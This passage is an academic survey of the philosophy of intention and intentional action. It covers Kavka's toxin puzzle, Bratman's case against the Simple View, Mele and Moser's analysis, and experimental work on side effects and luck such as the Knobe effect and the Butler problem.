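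In *The Will*, Carruthers uses cognitive science to explain how Bob stays on course when his phone buzzes halfway through. An active intention directs attention and memory searches towards whatever is relevant to carrying it out. When the brain selects one object of attention or one movement, it also somewhat suppresses the competitors. Signs of progress feel good and obstacles feel bad, so the thought of doing something that would get in the way is slightly unpleasant. If Carruthers is right, feelings and attention do part of the sustaining that Mele attributes to settledness. Both accounts can be true, since Carruthers describes some of the mechanisms by which an intention does what Mele says it does.

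Carruthers also denies that intentions themselves differ in strength. On his view, people's capacity to stick to their intentions varies instead, growing from childhood into early adulthood and dropping after a sleepless night. This fits Mele's thin notion of settledness, on which a person can be settled on something and still give it up easily.

### How confident must an intender be?

Hardly anyone would say that people who buy a lottery ticket intend to win, however much they want to, if they know that their chance is about one in a million. This suggests that intending requires some belief about one's prospects, or at least the absence of a certain belief. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for intending to do something:

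1. you believe that you will do it, or probably will;
2. you do not believe that you will not do it, or probably will not;
3. you have some degree of confidence that you will do it, perhaps well below a half;
4. you believe there is a chance that you can do it.

Condition 1 captures the confidence that often goes with intending. Velleman accepts it, since he thinks intending involves believing that one will succeed, and Bratman rejects it. Condition 2 is easier to meet, since people can meet it without having an opinion about whether they will succeed. It still excludes the lottery player, who believes the ticket will probably lose. Conditions 3 and 4 do not exclude the lottery player, though their defenders can say that intending to win requires something more.

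Mele favoured condition 2 in the early 1990s, but it has an awkward result for Alan, who decides to resist the urge to humiliate Carl but thinks he will probably give in. Under the condition, he cannot intend to leave Carl alone. Mele can say that Alan instead intends to try to leave Carl alone, which he can expect to do. Whether this sounds right depends on how much weight one gives to the fact that people ordinarily say someone "intends" to do something they expect to fail at.

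### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which someone has an excellent reason to intend to do something but no reason to do it. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight you intend to drink it the next afternoon, the billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You do not have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

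The money is harder to earn than it looks. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you do not intend tonight to drink the toxin. You could give yourself a new reason to drink it by signing a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't, but the billionaire forbids such arrangements. He also forbids hiring a hypnotist or making yourself forget the relevant facts. Muttering "I will drink that toxin" as midnight approaches does not amount to intending it. You would happily drink the toxin if drinking it earned you a million dollars, so fear of it is not the obstacle.

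Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want, just as they cannot believe whatever they want, because reasons for action constrain intentions as evidence constrains beliefs. He regards intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons to act, meaning features of the action or its consequences that the person values. You know that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so you cannot intend to drink it. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but it is the wrong kind of reason to produce it.

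Kavka's conclusion is compatible with Mele's view that deciding is an action. An action can be impossible in some circumstances, even for someone offered a million dollars to do it, just as no one can walk through a locked door for that sum. The puzzle does show that deciding is more than issuing a command to oneself.

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, argues that Kavka has misidentified the obstacle. His first counterexample is Fred, who arranges for the toxin to be in his tea tomorrow afternoon and for himself to forget about it by then. At midnight Fred intends to drink the toxin unintentionally, while sipping his tea. He knows that he will have no reason to drink toxin, only a reason to drink tea. Fred wins nothing, because he has broken the rule against forgetting. But that rule is a condition of the billionaire's offer, not of intending, so his case is still a counterexample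 to the claim that every intention rests on reasons for the intended action.

### Ted, who will drink the toxin anyway

Kavka could retreat to the narrower claim that an intention must rest on reasons for the action if carrying it out would mean performing the action intentionally. Fred's drinking would not be intentional, so this claim would not apply to him. Mele answers with the case of Ted, whom an evil genius has long been tricking into drinking any nonlethal liquid toxin nearby. Ted knows that this will happen again. He also knows that he never loses an intention unless he carries it out or intentionally gives it up, and that he would give it up only for a reason. He hates being ill, but he does not care whether he drinks toxins intentionally or by mistake.

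When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin whatever he does, so he might as well intend to drink it and be paid. He decides to stir it into a milkshake at 12:01 the next afternoon. Once the money arrives, he has no reason to abandon the intention, since giving it up would not spare him the illness. So he keeps it and drinks the milkshake intentionally, even though he never has a reason to drink the toxin.

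Mele argues that Ted can intend to drink the toxin even though he is sure to drink it anyway, because he can still choose whether to drink it intentionally. Ted sees drinking it intentionally and drinking it unintentionally as equally bad, much as a driver might see two routes to San Francisco as equally good. The driver can toss a coin and form an intention on that basis. Ted has a better basis for choosing than a coin toss, since he is offered a million dollars for picking one of his two options.

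Mele rejects another suggestion, that Ted's intention itself gives him a reason to drink. If you say you turned on your computer "because I intended to", you tell people that it was no accident, but you don't give your reason. Ted's dislike of being ill also gives him no reason to drop the intention, because trying to avoid the toxin would be pointless. In the same way, Sam, who cannot swim, would have no reason to try to swim the Channel, even for a prize of a million dollars.

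The weakest point in the argument is the claim that Ted drinks intentionally. Davidson held that nobody can act intentionally without a reason, so a follower of his could say that Ted's milkshake is a strange case of unintentional drinking, and that Ted, knowing this, could not have expected to drink intentionally. Mele answers that an action is intentional if someone consciously intends to do it now and the intention produces it without any fluke. Ted stirs, lifts and swallows just as he planned. The case is supposed to test the theory that intentional action requires a reason, so it would be odd to deny that he drinks intentionally only because of that theory.

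Setting aside unconscious intentions of the kind Freud described, Mele concludes that people cannot intend to do something while convinced that they will not do it. This explains why most people could not win the money. They know that they will have no reason to drink the toxin, infer that they will not drink it, and so cannot intend to. Kavka thinks the missing reason blocks the intention directly, whereas Mele thinks it does so only by leading people to believe that they will not drink. Ted, whose belief is different, can form the intention.

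The first three of the four belief conditions would also explain why an ordinary person fails to intend to drink the toxin. You are sure that you will not drink it, so you do not believe that you will, you do believe that you will not, and you have no real confidence that you will. But you do not doubt that you *can* drink it, so condition 4 does not explain the failure. Ted meets all four conditions. The puzzle therefore supports some link between intending and beliefs about what one will do, but it does not show whether intending requires as much confidence as conditions 1 to 3 require. Mele's conclusion concerns only people who are convinced that they will not act, so it is weaker than the condition he had favoured, which also excludes people who think they probably will not.

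Mele admits that his exception is small. It covers only people who are convinced that they will do something whether or not they intend to, and everyone else who does what they intended still acts for a reason. But such people need not be as strange as Ted. Kavka, who came to the puzzle from nuclear deterrence, pointed out to Mele that a president might be in Ted's position. The president might be convinced that, after a large nuclear attack, surviving generals would retaliate whatever the orders. This president sees no point in retaliation itself but thinks that announcing a sincere intention to retaliate would help prevent an attack. If intentions had to rest on reasons for the intended action, the president could not form this one. On Mele's view the president can, because the president already expects the retaliation to happen.

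## Is acting intentionally doing what one intended, or acting for a reason?

When Ted drinks his toxic milkshake, he does what he decided to do the night before, but he has no reason to drink it. Philosophers who agree about this can still disagree about whether he drinks it intentionally, because they accept different analyses of intentional action. In these two, "A" stands for any kind of action, such as flipping a switch:

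> The intention analysis: a person does A intentionally if and only if they do A as they intended to.

> The reason analysis: a person does A intentionally if and only if they do A for a reason.

The two analyses usually agree. On both, Davidson's man flips the switch intentionally but does not alert the prowler intentionally.

The word "as" matters in the intention analysis. Suppose a footballer intends to score with a shot, slips, and scores when the ball bounces in off her knee. She intended to score and did, but not as she intended. The analysis therefore requires both an intention to do A and a reasonable match between the plan and what happens.

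### The Simple View

The intention analysis implies that nobody does A intentionally without intending to do A. Bratman calls this claim the Simple View and rejects it. Frederick Adams and Hugh McCann accept it, but Di Nucci writes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that few other philosophers do.

The Simple View is attractive because someone who starts a car intentionally surely intends to do something, and starting the car is the obvious candidate. The view requires only that people who do A intentionally intend to do A at the time. This intention need not be a separate mental event before the action, so it is no objection that people do many things without stopping to form an intention.

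Velleman's view that intending to do something involves believing one will do it provides a quick argument against the Simple View. Davidson describes someone who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and doubts that it will work. If all ten come out because of their skill, the person has made ten copies intentionally. But they did not believe they would, so on Velleman's view they did not intend to.

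Bratman does not use this argument, because a defender of the Simple View can reject the belief condition, which Bratman himself doubts. For example, he might plan to stop at a bookshop on the way home without believing that he will, because he knows he may well forget once he is on his bike.

### Two targets

Bratman argues instead from a video game in which a player guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and the player doubts the missile will hit, but it does, because the player is skilful. The player hits the target intentionally. In a second version, the player is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand, hitting target 1 and missing target 2. The player still hits target 1 intentionally.

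Finally, suppose that the games are linked and that the player knows this. There is a reward for hitting either target, but nobody can hit both, because the machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit. The player tries for both targets anyway, since two attempts give a better chance of hitting one, and again hits target 1. Bratman argues as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
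2. If the Simple View is true, the player therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. The player was trying just as hard to hit target 2, for the same reasons, and so intended to hit target 2 as well.
4. Anyone who intends to do each of two things, knowing that they cannot do both, is irrational.
5. The player is not irrational, because trying for both targets is a sensible strategy.

If steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are right, the Simple View is false.

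A defender of the Simple View could reject step 4 by saying that only intentions for the future must be consistent. Bratman replies that a player who planned the games at breakfast still has the same intentions while playing, and that the rest of the day's plans still depend on them. He adds that nobody thinks beliefs about the present may be less consistent than beliefs about the future.

Perhaps the reward justifies the inconsistency, if intending to hit each target is the best way to win it. Bratman answers that the player only needs to *try* to hit each target. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that trying to hit a target simply is acting on an intention to hit it. Anscombe called trying to get something the primitive sign of wanting it, and Bratman concedes that a similar remark seems even truer of intending. But he thinks intentions also constrain a person's other plans. Someone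 who intended to hit target 1 would have to give up any plan to hit target 2, but the player gives up nothing. In Mele's terms, the player is settled on trying for each target, but not on hitting either one in particular.

A defender could also reject step 1 and say that the player intentionally hits *one of the targets*, but not target 1. Bratman agrees that this description would fit some similar cases, such as firing a single gun at two targets that are too close together to aim at separately. But in the linked games the player uses a different hand to aim at each target. The player steers one missile by watching target 1, hits that target through skill, and stops on seeing that the missile has hit it. Hitting target 1 intentionally does not seem to require anything more.

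The consistency requirement in step 4 is easier to doubt. In *Consistency Among Intentions and the ‘Simple View’*, Sverdlik argues that Bratman has not disproved the Simple View, though Sverdlik thinks it is false for other reasons. The article also uses a special sort of example to cast doubt on a widely accepted principle about rational intentions. If it is sometimes sensible to intend incompatible things, the linked games might be a counterexample to the consistency requirement rather than to the Simple View. Di Nucci (2009), in *Simply, false*, answers Sverdlik and four other critics, including Adams and McCann, and concludes that Bratman's argument succeeds. Both sides can agree that the player is behaving sensibly, but they disagree about whether someone in that state of mind intends to hit each target. Describing the game further is unlikely to settle this.

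### Intending something else

Other counterexamples to the Simple View don't depend on consistency. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) quotes one from Mele in which Alice is mowing her lawn. It would be strange to deny that she takes her next step intentionally. But she is good at mowing and nothing is in her way, so her intention to mow the lawn can produce the step without a further intention to take it.

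Santiago Amaya replies that people are often indifferent to the smaller actions they perform on the way to a goal. If Alice had skipped that step and still mowed the lawn as she intended, she would have made no mistake in carrying out her intention. Amaya concludes that such steps are better described as non-intentional.

This reply is less convincing when the person does care about the smaller action. In one of Bratman's examples, a skilled basketball player intends to take a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on the left foot. Suppose the player has recently injured that foot and notices while shooting that it is taking the weight. Bratman thinks the player stops on it intentionally, although the plan may still be just to take the shot. A defender of the Simple View could say that a player who notices this and carries on has come to intend it. But the player's planning has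 not changed, so the only reason to attribute a new intention seems to be to save the theory.

Bratman replaces the Simple View with a weaker claim, a version of what he calls the Single Phenomenon View. To do A intentionally, a person must be carrying out some intention, but it need not be an intention to do A. In the linked games, he suggests, it is enough that:

- the player wants to hit target 1 and for that reason intends to try to hit it;
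- the player hits it while carrying out that intention, and in the way they were trying to;
- this success depends, in an appropriate way, on the player's skill.

Bratman says that hitting target 1 is in the "motivational potential" of the player's intention, meaning that the player could hit it intentionally in carrying out that intention. He admits that the phrase is a placeholder for conditions like these, which a full theory would have to supply. Shepherd also prefers the weaker view, and mentions experiments suggesting that it fits non-philosophers' judgements better than the Simple View does.

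### Acting for a reason

The reason analysis comes from Anscombe and the early Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces their shared view to Aristotle's practical syllogism, in which one premise gives the agent's goal (light, for the man at the switch) and the other gives a way to reach it (flipping the switch).

As Di Nucci explains, Davidson's requirement that the reason fit the description of the action constrains what the man must believe. If he believes only that turning on the light would illuminate the room, he has no primary reason for *flipping the switch*. He also needs a belief about flipping it. His desire could be almost anything, such as to light the room, waste electricity or stretch his arm, as long as he believes that flipping the switch would achieve it.

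One can accept the reason analysis without accepting Davidson's view that reasons consist of desires and beliefs. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008) adopts the analysis but denies that our desires are normally among our reasons. If you sell your car because this will save money, that is your reason both for selling it and for wanting to sell it. The argument draws on Anscombe's claim that people who want something must see something good in it, even if they are mistaken.

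### Habits, doodles and smashed plates

Habitual actions pose little difficulty for the reason analysis. A driver who changes gear without thinking can usually say why, for example because the car was struggling uphill. Such actions are harder to explain on Davidson's causal version, which requires that a desire and a matching belief cause every one of them, and Di Nucci lists habitual and automatic actions among the challenges to it. A causal theorist can reply that the driver has known for years what changing gear does, and that this belief can have an effect without coming to mind.

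People also do things for no reason, such as doodling during a phone call or crossing and uncrossing their legs. A follower of Davidson might say that doodlers want to doodle for its own sake, and that this desire is their reason. Mele (2009), in *Intention and Intentional Action*, counts intrinsically motivated actions among the problems any analysis of intentional action must address.

*Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* argues that simply feeling like doing something is not a reason for doing it. If someone doodles because they enjoy it, the enjoyment is their reason. If they just felt like doodling, that explains why they doodled, but it does not identify anything they thought counted in favour of doodling.

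The paper therefore treats doodling as voluntary but not intentional, and says the issue is largely a matter of how we define "intentional". But this definition creates a problem for anyone who accepts Davidson's test for action. If nothing about the doodling is intentional, it is not an action, which is hard to believe of someone carefully shading in a row of cubes. Anscombe's own position is more flexible than the reason analysis. In *Intention*, she identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she accepts "for no particular reason" as an answer.

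Brian O'Shaughnessy gives a more marginal example than doodling: moving one's toes while reading, which he considers an action that is not intentional under any description. Shepherd denies that there are any such actions. He counts a twitch as a trivial intentional action if it comes from an urge to relieve discomfort, and as no action at all if it comes from noise in the brain's motor system.

In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse argued that people do some things intentionally because they are in the grip of an emotion, and not for any reason. She called these actions "arational". Her best-known example is a woman who, in a wave of hatred for Joan, tears at a photograph of Joan and gouges out the eyes. The woman does not believe that this will hurt Joan. She also need not be trying to express anything, so we cannot assume that she acts from a desire to express her hatred and a belief that damaging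 the photograph will do so. Saying that she wants to gouge out the eyes and believes that she is doing so does not show what appealed to her about it.

Smashing a plate in a rage is a similar case. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* suggests that people do not clearly intend such things either, in which case neither analysis would count arational actions as intentional. But someone who picks up a plate, aims it at the wall and throws another when the first one misses seems to be settled on smashing a plate for those few seconds, which is all that Mele's thin notion of settledness requires.

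### Where the two analyses part

| What the person does | As they intended? | For a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a switch to light the room | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts a prowler without knowing it | No | No |
| Drinks toxin that he expects to drink anyway (Ted) | Yes | No |
| Doodles during a phone call | Arguably yes | No |
| Smashes a plate in a rage | Arguably yes | No |
| Hits target 1 in the linked games | Arguably no | Yes, to win the reward |
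| Takes the next step while mowing (Alice) | Arguably no | Yes, to mow the lawn |

The first answer for the doodler follows Alonso's view that such people intend to doodle.

If everything in the table except alerting the prowler is intentional, the reason analysis wrongly excludes Ted, the doodler and the plate-smasher, and the intention analysis wrongly excludes the game player and Alice. Requiring both conditions would wrongly exclude all five. Accepting either condition as sufficient would give the right answers, but would not explain why two such different conditions should both make an action intentional.

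Bratman's weaker claim is more promising, because in all six cases the person is carrying out some intention. The player intends to try for target 1, and Alice intends to mow the lawn. If the intention analysis requires only a suitable intention, which need not be an intention to do A, it covers more of the cases than the reason analysis does. The intention analysis would still be wrong if people sometimes act intentionally without any intention.

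### Could a desire and a belief be enough?

Mele (1999), in *Is there a place for intention in an analysis of intentional action?*, asks whether a desire and a belief can cause an intentional action without an intention in between. If they can, a causal theorist could return to Davidson's 1963 view and analyze intentional action without mentioning intentions, even if planning for next week requires them.

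Bratman raises the same worry in a footnote. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you catch it, you do so intentionally, whereas blinking as it approaches is only a reflex. But you had no time to plan, and it is not obvious that you intended anything. Bratman wonders whether you have a general intention to protect yourself from flying objects, but leaves the question open. If you had no intention, he says, he would have to restrict his view to the central cases of intentional action.

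Ed's case shows that a desire and a belief are not always enough, because he has both and is still undecided. The ball-catcher never has to make up their mind, so perhaps the desire to catch the ball can produce the catch directly. Even so, something has to start the arm moving towards the ball and correct its path as the ball comes down. If a single state represents the catch as the thing to do, and starts and sustains the movement, it does the main things Mele thinks an intention does at the time of action. The state may last only half a second, but Mele does not require intentions to last.

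Whether an action can be intentional without an intention therefore depends on what intending requires. If intentions are essentially parts of plans, as Bratman's account suggests, the catcher may well lack one, but on Mele's account the catcher probably has one. Ordinary usage favours Mele, since people in his experiment readily agreed that Beth intended to slam on the brakes to avoid a dog. Sinhababu could accept this too, because on his view a suitably related desire and belief *are* an intention. He would then keep intentions in the analysis and disagree with Mele only about what they are made of.

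According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that an intentional action needs causes of this kind and think an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without any prior intention. The example of catching a ball gives their view little support, since the catcher is responding to the ball and wants to catch it.

### Mele and Moser's four clauses

In 1994 Mele and Paul Moser published a detailed version of the intention analysis, which Shepherd still considers the most convincing one available. Put more simply than in the original, it holds that a person does A intentionally at a certain time if and only if:

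1. the person does A at that time, and doing it is an action;
2. in doing A, the person suitably follows, and so is guided by, a plan contained in one of their intentions;
3. either (a) the way they actually do A does not differ significantly from the way that their evidence makes by far the most likely, or (b) their doing A shows a reliable skill at doing A in that way;
4. the route they follow in carrying out the plan is a suitably reliable way of doing A in the circumstances, and it is reliable because they have suitable control over whether they succeed.

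None of the clauses mentions a reason for doing A, so Ted can meet all four.

Clause 1 excludes things that merely happen to a person, such as the sleeper's arm rising. It does not say what an action is, and Shepherd prefers an analysis that starts from behaviour and explains when it amounts to intentional action. Clause 1 also makes the analysis circular for a follower of Davidson, because it explains intentional action in terms of action, and on Davidson's view an action is an event that is intentional under some description.

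Clause 2 excludes what people do without following a plan to do it, such as misreading a sign. It also excludes flukes in which an intention sets off a movement but does not guide it, though Di Nucci argues that it fails to exclude some flukes. Although the clause does not require an intention specifically to do A, Mele and Moser think that people who do A intentionally must be aiming at A, so they deny that foreseen side effects are intentional.

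Their case for clause 3 involves Ann, who hands out admission slips at a concert hall, blue ones to men from her left pocket and red ones to women from her right. She wears white gloves and does not look at the slips. The slip she takes out for Harry is a piece of white litmus paper that turns blue when a bare hand touches it. Harry therefore receives a blue slip, as Ann planned, but only by coincidence. All her evidence suggests that he will get a blue slip because she hands him one that is already blue, which is not what happens.

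Part (b) of clause 3 keeps the requirement about evidence from excluding too much. A cyclist may have been taught a false theory of how she stays upright and still ride intentionally, because she rides skilfully. Mele and Moser count someone as skilled at something only if, when they intend to do it, they tend to succeed more often than they would by chance.

Shepherd thinks the analysis does not need a separate clause about evidence. In his view, misleading evidence matters because it gives people bad plans, which are less likely to succeed. On his simpler analysis, acting intentionally is exercising enough control to bring one's behaviour close to a good plan. This explains Ann's case less directly, because her plan is excellent and works nearly every time. The problem is that on this occasion it succeeds in a way she had no reason to expect.

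Clause 4 excludes successes that depend too much on luck, even when the odds are good. In one example, Mike wins twenty dollars if he rolls anything except a double six with two fair dice. He wants to win, plans to avoid a double six, and rolls a seven. His chance of success was 35 in 36, but he had no control over how the dice landed, so Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally avoided a double six.

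Mele and Moser explain "reliable" by imagining an observer who knows the person's skill and the accurate evidence the person has about their prospects. This observer should be able to predict reasonably that the attempt will succeed. This standard looks too strict for Bratman's game player, who doubts that the missile will hit, and for a basketball player who makes four in ten three-point shots, which Shepherd calls a great number. Such basketball players surely score intentionally when the ball goes in, so "suitably reliable" must sometimes mean reliable for a task that difficult.

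Shepherd thinks Mele and Moser are wrong about Mike. He compares Mike with Nash, who makes 92 percent of his free throws. Nash can prevent some misses by concentrating or taking a deep breath, but he misses other shots even when he has done everything he can. If a high success rate is enough to make Nash's successful shots intentional, Shepherd argues, it should be enough for Mike. Mele and Moser can reply that Nash, unlike Mike, influences his success rate. But Shepherd also cites Joshua Gert's example of someone who sets off a device with a 92 percent chance of killing another person. The killer cannot change the odds either, and if the victim dies, hardly anyone would deny that the killing was intentional.

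## Are foreseen side effects and lucky successes intentional?

Bill knows that vacuuming his carpets today will make Beth sneeze. He counts this as a reason to wait, but he thinks it is important to vacuum today, so he does, and he notices her sneezing as he works. On both the intention analysis and the reason analysis, he does not make her sneeze intentionally, because her sneezing is not part of his plan and he has no reason to bring it about. But it also sounds wrong to say that he makes her sneeze unintentionally, since he knows he is doing it, unlike the man who alerts a prowler without knowing that anyone is there.

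### Doing knowingly what one does not intend

Gilbert Harman and Michael Bratman would say that Bill intentionally makes Beth sneeze without intending to. In Harman's 1976 example, a sniper fires at a target knowing that the shot will alert the enemy to his presence. He would prefer to stay hidden, but he thinks the shot is worth the risk. According to Harman, the sniper alerts the enemy intentionally but does not intend to.

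The second half of this verdict is easy to defend. The sniper does not look for ways to make his shot louder, and he has not failed at anything he set out to do if the enemy hears nothing. In Mele's terms, he is settled on firing but not on alerting anyone.

It is harder to say why the sniper alerts the enemy *intentionally*. Harman and Bratman answer that the reasons people had for *not* doing something can affect whether they do it intentionally, but don't affect whether they intend it in the same way. Bill saw a reason not to make Beth sneeze and went ahead anyway. He also knows he is flattening the pile of the carpet, but nobody minds that, and people are less tempted to say he does it intentionally.

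If Harman and Bratman are right, Bill's case is another counterexample to the Simple View. It is consistent with Bratman's weaker claim, because Bill makes Beth sneeze while carrying out an intention to vacuum.

Mele allows that it may fit ordinary usage to say that Bill intentionally makes Beth sneeze, and that most non-philosophers might agree. But he wants to explain how people produce their intentional actions, and if making Beth sneeze is one of them, the explanation has to cover both actions that people are trying to perform and actions that they are not. Mele suggests that philosophers with this aim should look for a narrower notion of intentional action, on which reasons against acting don't affect whether an action is intentional. There is a good case for this, because Bill's plan to vacuum starts and guides his movements, while Beth's sneezing has no role in guiding them. To explain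 why he makes her sneeze, we only need to explain why he vacuums and add that vacuuming makes her sneeze.

Mele has also defended a third option, that some actions are neither intentional nor unintentional. E. J. Lowe proposed this option in 1978, and *Intentional, Unintentional, or Neither?* (2012) explores it for both side effects and lucky successes. "Unintentionally" usually suggests an accident or ignorance, and Bill's case involves neither. With the third option, Mele can deny that Bill makes Beth sneeze intentionally without implying that he does it by accident.

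### The chairman experiment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a case like Bill's. In one version, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says that he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help". Each person read one version, chosen at random.

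Of those who read the first version, 82 percent said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while only 23 percent of those who read the second said he intentionally helped it. Knobe found a similar difference when he asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant knowingly sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent said he put them there intentionally, but when his order took them out of it, only 30 percent said he did that intentionally.

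Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the two men deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who assigned more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggests that the difference in praise and blame may explain the difference in judgements about intention.

Both Knobe and Mele changed their minds because of these findings. Knobe and Bertram Malle had concluded in 1997 that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about. Mele had argued in 2001 that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he withdrew this claim in response to an earlier version of Knobe's paper.

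The experiment supports Harman and Bratman's verdict better than it supports their explanation. Bill treats Beth's sneezing as a reason not to vacuum, but the chairman does not treat environmental harm as a reason against the programme. People who say he harmed the environment intentionally may be thinking of a reason he should have considered.

### Why does harm seem more intentional than help?

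*The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not. In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe draws a related distinction between the view that moral judgements are part of people's basic ability to tell what others do intentionally and the view that they only interfere with an ability that is not itself moral.

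Fred Adams and Annie Steadman take the second kind of view. As Knobe acknowledges, they do not dispute that people use the word "intentionally" in this way. But they think people who say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may only be trying not to seem to excuse him. If so, people who are given another way to condemn him should no longer say it. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to confirm this in 2021, when they found that people tended to agree with a statement that the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame.

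Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, object that someone might accept this long statement just because of the part about blame. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined each answer about intention with each answer about responsibility. If Adams and Steadman were right, people should have preferred the statement that the chairman was to blame but did not act intentionally. Only 21 percent ranked it first, while 52 percent chose the statement that he acted intentionally and was to blame. In a second study, with 250 people, rating one statement rather than all four made no significant difference. These results count strongly against the idea that people call the harm intentional just to express blame.

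Others think the two versions of the story are less alike than they look. According to the University of Illinois, Sean Laurent argues that people answer different questions when they judge harmful and helpful side effects. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) uses six studies to dispute the claim that blame distorts these judgements. It points out that Knobe's result conflicts with the usual assumption that people do something intentionally only if they want it to happen.

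Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, argues that the concept of intentional action gives people a quick way to decide which behaviour deserves their attention, since they come across far more than they have time to evaluate. They can usually apply it without knowing much about an action's consequences. But readers of Knobe's stories learn the moral stakes without extra effort, so they take these into account as well. Kelley thinks this affects their answer only when the agent has a middling degree of control over what happens. Forgetting a partner's birthday deserves criticism, but nobody thinks it is intentional, because it involves no control of the relevant kind.

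Kelley applies the same idea to studies of cultures where the effect is reversed and people more readily call good side effects intentional, suggesting that these cultures may prioritize praise in such cases. This is possible, but an explanation that fits both the effect and its reverse needs independent evidence of what each culture prioritizes.

### Winning at dice and shooting with one bullet

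Luck creates a similar conflict between what people say and what philosophers have proposed. An expert marksman who hits the bull's-eye does so intentionally. Suppose a novice also aims at the bull's-eye, but his hand slips and his wild shot hits it anyway. Most people are reluctant to say that he hit it intentionally, and Mele and Moser's clause about luck also implies that he did not.

Ronald Butler described a harder case in 1977. Brown hopes to roll a six in a game of dice, and does. We would not say he rolled it intentionally. But if he puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the chamber, fires at Smith and kills him, we would say he killed Smith intentionally, even though his chance of success was one in six in both cases.

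Nadelhoffer (2004), in *The Butler problem revisited*, tested these reactions on students, giving each one story and one question. Some of the stories came from earlier work by Mele and Steven Sverdlik, who had argued that Butler's comparison was unfair because rolling the six is Brown's means of winning, whereas killing Smith is his goal. Mele and Sverdlik therefore described a game in which Brown fires the revolver at a paper target, and a murder in which a camera will set off a bomb in Smith's building if Brown rolls a six.

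| What Brown does | Question | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls a six and wins a game | Did he intentionally roll a six? | 10% |
| Rolls a six and wins a game | Did he intentionally win? | 62.5% |
| Rolls a six and sets off the bomb | Did he intentionally roll a six? | 55% |
| Rolls a six and sets off the bomb | Did he intentionally kill Smith? | 87.5% |
| Fires at a target with one bullet in six chambers | Did he intentionally hit the bull's-eye? | 75% |
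| Fires at Smith with one bullet in six chambers | Did he intentionally kill Smith? | 92.5% |

The difference between means and goals explains part of Butler's puzzle, since far more students said that Brown intentionally won the game than that he intentionally rolled the six. But it does not explain why connecting the die to a bomb raised the share who said he intentionally rolled the six from 10 to 55 percent, even though the bomb gives him no more control over the die.

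Mele thought that people give answers like these because they mistakenly assume that anyone morally responsible for doing something must have done it intentionally. He expected them to give up this assumption if reminded of negligence. Nadelhoffer tested this by first asking 40 students about Bob, who drives home very drunk and kills a family of five. They blamed Bob severely, but 92 percent said he did not kill the family intentionally. When they then read the bomb story, 47.5 percent still said that Brown rolled the six intentionally, so the reminder had made little difference.

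Nadelhoffer concludes that skill cannot be necessary for intentional action as people ordinarily understand it, because no skill could have helped Brown roll a six. The bomb story is not decisive evidence for this, since the students who read it were almost evenly divided. The finding that 62.5 percent said Brown won the game intentionally may be better evidence, because the game story involves neither skill nor wrongdoing.

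### Did it happen because the agent wanted it?

Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, proposes that people judge an outcome intentional to the extent that they think the agent's desire for it caused it. People regard some causes as stronger than others. When lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen in the air is also a cause, but we think of the lightning as the more important one. Quillien draws on research suggesting that people look for two things in a strong cause:

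- necessity: without the cause, the outcome would not have happened;
- robustness: the cause would still have produced the outcome if the circumstances had been slightly different.

The expert's desire to hit the bull's-eye was both necessary and robust. The novice's desire was necessary, because he would not have fired without it, but it was not robust, because it is easy to imagine him wanting to hit the bull's-eye just as much and missing.

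In the first of three studies, 198 people read about an expert and a novice who each hit a bull's-eye, and about an expert and a novice who each shot an aunt for her money. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether the man did it intentionally and whether it happened because he wanted it to. Experts averaged 6.65 for intention and 6.56 for causation, while novices averaged 5.19 and 5.35. Skill made less difference to both ratings when the target was the aunt. Quillien had expected this because people tend to treat wrongdoing as a stronger cause, but skill may also have mattered less because an aunt is easier to hit than a bull's-eye.

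In the second study, 673 people read about one of two gambles. In one, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that sends an arrow down one of ten paths at random. The arrow goes down path eight, where Bill is. In the other, Sally pushes a button on a game show, and a machine picks a ball at random from a container with many purple balls and only a few green ones. It picks a green ball, which wins her a car.

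| Outcome | "Intentionally" | "Because she wanted to" |
|---|---|---|
| Joan kills Bill | 6.01 | 5.39 |
| Joan sends the arrow down path eight | 2.62 | 2.68 |
| Sally wins the car | 2.70 | 2.22 |
| Sally gets a green ball | 2.20 | 2.20 |

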